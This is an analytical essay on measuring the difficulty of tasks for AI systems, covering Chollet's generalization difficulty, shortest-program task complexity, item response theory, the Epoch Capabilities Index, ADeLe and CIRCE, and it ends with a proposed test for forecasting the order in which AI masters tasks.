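In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things, but a chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Measuring it requires knowing the range of tasks, what the system knew at the start, what experience it had, and how far it had to go beyond that experience to do the tasks.

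His term for this last factor is **generalization difficulty**. It compares the shortest program that performs well enough on the test with the shortest program that does best on the training examples:

generalization difficulty = (extra program length needed for the test, given the training solution) / (full program length needed for the test).

If the test requires a 1,000-bit program, the difficulty is 0.05 when the training solution supplies 950 of those bits and 0.9 when it supplies only 100.

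Suppose a sea lion trains only on panels whose dots are all the same size. Comparing darkness works perfectly there, so that is the shortest training solution. If the test then uses dots of different sizes and requires 95% accuracy, the animal has to count, and its training solution is of little use. If it had trained on dots of different sizes, the same test would have had a generalization difficulty near zero. Generalization difficulty therefore depends on both the test and the training that came before it.

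Chollet published a benchmark called ARC alongside the definition. Its puzzles rely only on knowledge close to what people are thought to be born with. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs its successors. According to the foundation, people can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, but the best model scored 0.50% in March 2026. Chollet's account explains that result well. The puzzles were unlike anything in the models' training, so skill gained from training on other tasks didn't help.

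By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The puzzles were the same kind as before, so the systems had changed. Newer models may learn more efficiently, or developers may have trained them on many similar puzzles, which would lower the generalization difficulty. Chollet's account allows both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what the models were trained on, which developers mostly keep secret.

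This makes the account a poor forecasting tool. It would have fitted a September score of 5% as well as 62.7%, since a small gain could have been explained by developers giving their models little relevant training. But the account does suggest an experiment. Someone could write new interactive puzzles based on different principles and keep them private. If models have become better learners, they should immediately do nearly as well on the new set. Scores should fall back towards their March level if the gain came from relevant training instead.

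### The shortest program, given a model

The most recent definition measures how much information a particular model still lacks for a task. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) set out to test the claim that language models learn nearly everything during pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. This required them to measure how much information the later training adds.

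They define a task *T* by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is

C(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program *P* that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on *T*.

If the task is grade-school mathematics and δ is 90%, this is the shortest program that gets 90% of the problems right when it can use the model. Without the model, the program would have to contain everything it needed to know about language and arithmetic. The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

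Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. The researchers looked for short programs in three ways.

1. They put instructions or a few worked examples in front of each question and left the model unchanged.
2. They included some training examples in the program, which trains the model on them before answering. The model itself helps to compress the examples, because text that it finds predictable takes few bits to store.
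3. They trained a small set of extra parameters and stored those in the program.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, stored training examples among medium-length ones, and extra parameters among the longest. The table shows some of the measurements for models after the first stage of pretraining. Olmo3 and SmolLM3 are openly published models, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

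| Model and task | Program length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, school mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% correct |
| Olmo3 32B, school mathematics | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% correct |
| Olmo3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | BLEU of 34.43, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3 7B, school mathematics | about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | its maximum, 67.6% |
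| SmolLM3 3B, school mathematics | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | its maximum, 58.4% |

Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, raised one of them to 72.2%. The same methods could raise a version of Olmo3 7B with random weights to only 1.1%, so pretraining supplied nearly all the ability.

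Later training made good performance at mathematics much easier to reach. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to do its best. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved its performance. That training included examples from the same mathematics collection, which may explain part of the change.

This measure comes close to the reduction that forecasters need. If θ is a model that has mastered contract briefs and *T* is writing patent briefs, C(*T*_δ | θ) is the amount of a single resource needed to take the model from contract briefs to patent briefs. The measure also requires a stated task, level and model, so it has more of the parts in the first table than any earlier attempt.

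Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, but they still leave out two important factors, the work of finding the program and the time it takes to run. A developer might use hundreds of thousands of graded examples to find a few kilobytes of extra parameters, and only the kilobytes would count. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length is very short, and with unlimited time it would find a proof of every theorem that has one. By this measure, proving theorems is easier than solving school word problems. Adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, as Levin did, would correct that.

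Upper limits also can't prove that a task is hard. A short program that succeeds proves that the task is easy for that model, but if a long search finds none, a better program may still exist.

### Can a relative measure still rank tasks?

Each attempt has made difficulty depend more on who is doing the task. A sceptic could conclude that tasks have no difficulty of their own, so a general theory is impossible. The measurements seem to support this. To reach its maximum score on the same mathematics problems, SmolLM3 needed a program ten thousand times as long as Olmo3 7B's, and its maximum was lower. Most of that length may have gone into the last few points, but no property of school mathematics can explain such a gap.

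A task does have a complexity that doesn't depend on any model, which is the length of the shortest program that does it from scratch, so the objection is too strong if taken literally. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the computer or programming language changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for all tasks. If that constant is 5,000 bits, two tasks whose lengths differ by more than 10,000 bits will stay in the same order after the change, while closer ones may swap.

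However, that general measure is of little use to a forecaster. Nobody knows how to estimate it for a task like writing legal briefs, since that would mean finding the shortest program that can do the task without a trained model. Developers also build on last year's model and the data they have rather than starting from scratch, so the order in which AI masters tasks depends on what that model and data lack.

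The better reply to the sceptic is that a relative measure can still rank tasks for one family of systems, such as transformers trained on internet text and then on graded problems. Complexity theorists already rank versions of the five-cups task for transformers. Nearly all the language models people make forecasts about belong to a single family, so a ranking for that family would cover most of the forecasts in dispute.

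An experiment could test whether such a ranking exists. Researchers could choose 20 tasks, fix a score for each, and find the shortest programs that bring this year's models up to those scores. Then they could record the order in which later models reach the same scores without adaptation. If program length were unrelated to this order, the rank correlation between the two would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a result of 0.6 or more would be good evidence for the measure. The 2026 measurements can't settle the question because they cover only three main tasks, each with its own kind of score.

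Even a good ranking of tasks by difficulty would last only as long as the family of models it describes. In early 2024, most models answered without a long chain of thought. That September, OpenAI released o1, which produces one before answering, so a ranking based on the earlier models might not have applied to it. Comparing rankings from before and after such a change would show how much of the order stayed the same. This is the closest equivalent to checking whether a result in complexity theory holds on a different machine.

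The tasks that forecasters care about most are the hardest to rank by difficulty. If no known program brings any model up to the judges' standard for legal briefs, researchers have no program length to compare with those for other tasks. They could instead measure how long a program must be to meet lower standards, and how quickly that length grows as the standard rises. Raising Olmo3 32B's score in school mathematics from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs the researchers tried did not improve much on that. Someone extrapolating from those figures would have expected 90% to need much more information, or a better model.

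## Can difficulty be measured before a system has tried the task?

To rank tasks that AI hasn't mastered, a forecaster has to estimate their difficulty without any successes to learn from. Examiners have an easier problem because they can count how many candidates got a question right, but that count also depends on the candidates' ability. Item response theory, a statistical model that psychologists use for such tests, separates a question's difficulty from the candidates' ability by placing both on a common scale. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, and some have tried to predict a task's difficulty on that scale from its description alone.

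### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In a common version of the model, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the candidate's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how steeply success rises with ability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With θ = 2, *b* = 1 and *a* = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task in place of *b*.

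A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best fit a grid of passes and failures. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the scale's zero is arbitrary.

The slope matters to a forecaster because it can make the order in which AI masters two tasks depend on the success rate that counts as mastery. Suppose one set of tax returns mixes trivial cases with very hard ones, so success rises slowly with ability (*b* = 0, *a* = 0.5), and the returns in a second set are all moderately hard (*b* = 1, *a* = 2).

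| Ability | Success on the mixed set | Success on the uniform set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

As AI improves, it reaches 50% on the mixed set first. But it reaches 90% on the uniform set first, at an ability of 2.1 compared with 4.4 for the mixed set. Many researchers use a simpler version, the Rasch model, which gives every question the same slope. That assumption alone makes the order the same at every level.

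When every system gets a question wrong, its difficulty is even harder to estimate, because a difficulty of 10 fits the results about as well as a difficulty of 100. Researchers often add an assumption that pulls extreme estimates back towards the average, but the estimate then reflects the assumption as much as the task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers rarely test all their models on the same benchmarks, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a model like the one above to compare systems anyway. They treated each benchmark as one large question and used its average score in place of passes and failures:

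score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))).

They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with newer data as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.28 and a slope of 3, they would score about 12%, 50% and 75%. Real scores were often close to the fitted ones. The formula explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The capability number also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single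 benchmark.

A single number therefore describes language models fairly well. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Greg Burnham, who looked for the few combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. Two combinations explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

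If general capability explained everything and all the slopes were equal, every improving model would master benchmarks in the same order. But a strong general factor is weaker evidence for a fixed order than it seems. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary rise together, though neither causes the other. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so even unrelated skills will look like one factor when the data cover several years. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and none tests physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

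The second factor allows the order of difficulty to differ between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho's team took this as weak evidence that the two developers had trained their models for different things. A forecaster's difficulty ranking of these two benchmarks could therefore be right for only one of the companies.

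The index is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which matter most to forecasters. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the curve is flat and difficulty is hard to estimate. Ho's team thought that, for this reason, their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. In December 2025 they rated the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, as well beyond the best models' abilities. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4.

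### Rating what a question demands

An alternative is to rate the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", which has no upper limit. In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might demand level 4 of understanding other minds and level 0 of quantitative reasoning.

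A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, producing a collection called ADeLe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which describes the same collection, defines the demands as what a fully competent solver would need. A rating therefore doesn't depend on which models exist, unlike a difficulty estimated from their results.

To profile a model, researchers run it on the collection and plot how its success falls as the demand on each scale rises. The level at which success breaks down is its ability on that scale. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and its ability there is only 2. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the ratings and a system's past results. Across 15 language models, the statistical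 model predicted success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

Some of this predictive power comes from how a question is presented. Ten easy additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one addition but require no more mathematical ability. A multiple-choice question can be easier than an open one because a model can guess. The researchers rate both features separately, and expected them, along with how unusual a question is, to explain an important part of models' success. A forecaster comparing law with plumbing would want to know how much predictive power remains without these features.

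### Seven golfers and a wedding

In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) independently tested ADeLe while developing a rival method. CIRCE applies to problems with stated constraints, such as seating wedding guests who must sit together or apart. A language model lists the problem's variables and constraints without solving it, and an ordinary program turns the list into a network. A statistical model then predicts success from the network's shape.

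One pair of puzzles shows why the network's shape might matter. Both puzzles give the same six clues about the order in which seven golfers finish, including that Amy finishes last. A small model called Qwen3.5-9B was right all ten times when asked who finished last, but wrong all ten times when asked who finished second to last. In the network, the first question connects directly to the clue about Amy, while the second depends on combining several clues. CIRCE gave the model an 80% chance of solving the first puzzle and a 28% chance of solving the second.

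Hong's team used 200 problems from each of seven benchmarks and had four models attempt each problem ten times. They judged the predictions by AUROC and log loss. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores about 0.5. Log loss penalises confident mistakes. Giving a 90% chance of success to an attempt that fails produces a loss of 2.3, while giving it 60% produces a loss of 0.9.

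| Prediction based on | AUROC (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated probability | 0.591 | 0.466 |
| A numerical summary of the text | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.691 | 0.484 |
| CIRCE's networks | 0.730 | 0.421 |

ADeLe ranked problems better than the other existing methods, but its probabilities were slightly worse than giving every problem the average success rate, which would have scored 0.481. ADeLe was at a disadvantage in this test because each predictor learned from only about 160 problems. Hong and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the ADeLe paper, so ADeLe's reported accuracy may have changed since 2025.

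CIRCE did better, but for every model and benchmark, it needed that model's results on about 160 similar problems before it could make predictions. It's unclear whether it can carry over to a new model or a new kind of problem. It also can't be used on a legal case or a sales call, where much of the work is finding out what the constraints are.

### From a task's description to its difficulty

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied a problem closer to the forecaster's. They tried to predict how difficult tasks would be for AI agents, systems that use tools and act over many steps, without running any agent on those tasks. Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas such as software, web navigation, mathematics and office work. They estimated each task's actual difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to the results of 497 agents.

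The predictions start from a language model's written reasoning about the task. Smaller models then read the reasoning, and a program measures how uncertain these models are about each next word. The full method adds other information, such as the length and structure of the task's description. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty.

| Information used | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | Tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark |
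|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | about 0 | about 0 |
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| One model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All the information | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.225 is higher than the correlation for description length, but still low. In a further analysis, the full method correctly ordered about 60% of task pairs from an unfamiliar benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing, and the results varied widely between benchmarks.

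Even these figures are for a simpler problem than predicting which tasks AI will master first. Krsteski and Meyer scored tasks only against others in the same benchmark, because a developer choosing tasks for a test needs that comparison. Their results therefore show which web-navigation tasks are harder than others, but not whether web navigation is harder than mathematics.

They also found that AUROC can make a useless forecast look good when the data mix strong and weak agents. Strong agents succeed more often whatever the task, so someone can predict many results knowing only how good each agent is. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.806, although neither method could rank two tasks from the same benchmark. CIRCE's scores avoid this problem because Hong's team calculated them separately for each model and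 benchmark.

Some tasks look hard because they are broken. In SWE-bench Verified, agents solved one programming task only 9% of the time, while Krsteski and Meyer's method predicted roughly average difficulty. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's instructions left out necessary information. Ranking unsolved tasks by how badly current systems do will place such tasks among the hardest, and better AI may never solve them.

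### Asking the models

A model's ratings of itself might help predict whether it will fail a task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to attempt 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating improved AUROC over confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks.

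These ratings came after the attempt, so they can't be used to predict difficulty. In a separate experiment, models assessed a question first and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer right. This rose to 35.2% if it first assessed its confidence, and to 39.4% if it assessed the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% when it had to answer to 53.0% when it assessed effort.

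Larger models also gave the same tasks lower effort ratings, as one would expect if the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. Such ratings are useful to someone deciding whether to trust a current model with a question, but a forecaster would need ratings from a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Matching models to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended ADeLe's approach to ordinary work. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions. They also asked 410 employees which mental abilities mattered most for activities such as checking, coding and building rapport. Each employee chose five abilities for an imaginary robot helper and divided 100 points among them. A model's suitability score is the average of its abilities, weighted by those points.

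Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. The employees had weighted abilities similarly for most kinds of work, with planning, memory and language near the top for almost all of them. The method therefore distinguished between models much better than between activities, which limits its use for forecasting which activities AI will master first.

Importance also isn't the same as difficulty. A shop assistant adding up a bill and a physicist checking a calculation might both give quantitative reasoning 40 points, though the physicist needs far more of it. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores compare models and don't give the probability that a model will succeed. They tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, and it ranked about 90% of pairs correctly by suitability, compared with 50% for guessing. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the method,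 and they did not compare the scores with results from real work.

One of those assumptions is about how abilities combine. A model with excellent language and poor planning may still manage a project if its strengths make up for its weaknesses, but it will fail if its weakest ability sets the limit. The choice between these assumptions can change which task is predicted to come first, and the right choice may differ from one task to another.

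### When the models change

All of these methods rely on data from existing systems, which is enough to predict how such a system will do on a new question. Predicting the order in which AI will master tasks also requires the tasks to keep roughly the same difficulty ranking when developers change how they build and train models.

Prunty's team argue that a task's demands are more stable than any judgment about AI, because they are properties of the task itself. A forecaster could rate a task once and then wait for models' abilities to meet its demands. But predicting the order in which AI will master tasks would still require predicting how fast each ability will improve. The ratings may also miss what makes a task hard for a machine. Prunty's team acknowledge that a human programmer relies heavily on planning and memory for procedures, while a model may succeed by recognising patterns in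 code.

There is some evidence that the ranking of tasks by difficulty is stable. Krsteski and Meyer assumed a fixed ranking, giving each task a single difficulty for agents dating from 2023 to 2026, and this described the results well, with an AUROC of 0.937. The fit would have been poor if tasks had often changed places in the ranking. But they did not test the assumption, and they checked the fit on the same results they had used to estimate the difficulties, which makes it look better than it is.

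The evidence for reversals is also indirect. Zhou's team found that larger models mainly gained knowledge, while models trained to reason at length gained in mathematics, logic and, perhaps surprisingly, understanding other minds. Suppose one task requires level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning, and another requires level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. Which task is harder then depends on the model. A large model with knowledge of 4.5 and reasoning of 3 can do only the first, while a small reasoning model with knowledge of 3 and reasoning of 4.5 can do only the second.

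This kind of change has already happened at the frontier. According to Ho's team, every model that set a new best capability score between October 2024 and the time of their paper was a reasoning model. A trend drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Even a small error in the average pace can hide large changes in the order in which AI masters individual tasks.

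Profiles of more recent models also show uneven gains. In Prunty's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and simulating actions, while the next-best model scored 2.37. Differences in language and knowledge were much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash was strongest at social understanding, while the other five models, including its successor Gemini 3 Flash, were strongest at factual knowledge. The order of these two abilities reversed between generations, although the estimates are uncertain and concern abilities rather than tasks.

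When two tasks switch their order of difficulty for AI by a wide margin, the most likely cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In fourteen months, AI went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to almost all of it, but GPT-6 Astra still fails most of HumanSightBench's counting questions. If the best models of July 2025 did better on those questions than on Tier 4, research mathematics used to be harder for AI than counting and is now easier. Showing this would require running the older models on the same pictures. Even if the switch were confirmed, something other than reinforcement learning could have caused it, since developers changed much else in those months.

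Krsteski and Meyer's data might allow a broader check. A researcher could estimate each task's difficulty twice, once from agents released before September 2024 and once from those released in 2026, and correlate the two rankings. Only tasks with both passes and failures in each period would be informative. Chance would also lower the correlation, so the researcher would also need to compare two random halves of the 2026 agents. If the correlation were 0.9 between the halves but only 0.5 between the old and new agents, the ranking would have changed a great deal.

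### A test for order forecasts

A fair test of a rule for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks has to start with tasks that are still unsolved. People who choose a rule today already know which tasks AI has mastered, so looking back can't show whether anyone could have predicted the order.

1. People who won't be making forecasts compile a long list of tasks from many kinds of work and draw 100 at random. This avoids the bias towards interesting tasks that makes Moravec's paradox look stronger. They leave out tasks that AI has already mastered and check that skilled people can do the rest from the instructions given.
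2. They fix the level of mastery for each task, including quality, reliability, cost and permitted tools. For a legal brief, the standard might be the blind comparison with lawyers' work, at no more than a lawyer's price. They also set a second, stricter level, since the order may differ between the two.
3. Each forecaster publishes a rule and the full ranking it gives. The rule must be clear enough for a stranger to apply it and get nearly the same ranking. One rule might use ADeLe's ratings, another verifiability, and another the length of the shortest program that brings a current model up to a lower standard.
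4. The organisers add two rankings for comparison. One orders tasks by how long they take skilled people, and the other uses the median forecast of a panel of experts.
5. An independent team tries every task with each leading new model, using questions it keeps private. Otherwise a task could seem hard only because no laboratory had bothered with it, as may have happened with Angry Birds.
6. The team records when AI first reaches each level and calculates the rank correlation for every rule.

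Tasks still unsolved when the test ends have no actual rank. The team can rank them all as tied for last, or count only pairs in which AI has mastered at least one task. It should choose a method at the start.

With only the expert surveys' 32 milestones, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be luck. With 100 tasks, a random ranking would exceed 0.2 only about once in 40 tries. Comparing two rules takes more data than showing that one beats chance. If one rule's true correlation is 0.5 and another's is 0.2, the gap between them is about 1.5 times its typical random error with 40 tasks and about 2.5 times with 100. These figures assume that the two rules' errors are independent and that AI masters the tasks one at a time. If a single new model masters 30 of them on the same day, the test contains much less information than the number of tasks suggests.

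The organisers should also report separately how well each rule ranks tasks of the same kind and tasks of different kinds. Ranking tasks by human time might work within programming but fail between programming and nursing, and a single correlation would hide that failure.

Publishing the list could change the order, because developers might train their systems for the tasks on it. Keeping the exact questions private would stop the systems from memorising answers, but developers could still train them on the same kind of work. To test for this effect, the organisers could keep a second random sample of tasks secret, deposit its rankings with a trusted third party, and see whether AI masters the public tasks sooner than the secret ones.

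The test would have to span at least one change in training as large as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A rule that works for two years of similar models may only describe how developers currently train them. If its score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after such a change, forecasters would have to replace the rule whenever training methods change. If it stays near 0.5 and beats human time and the experts both before and after, the rule has measured something about the tasks that persists beyond one generation of models.
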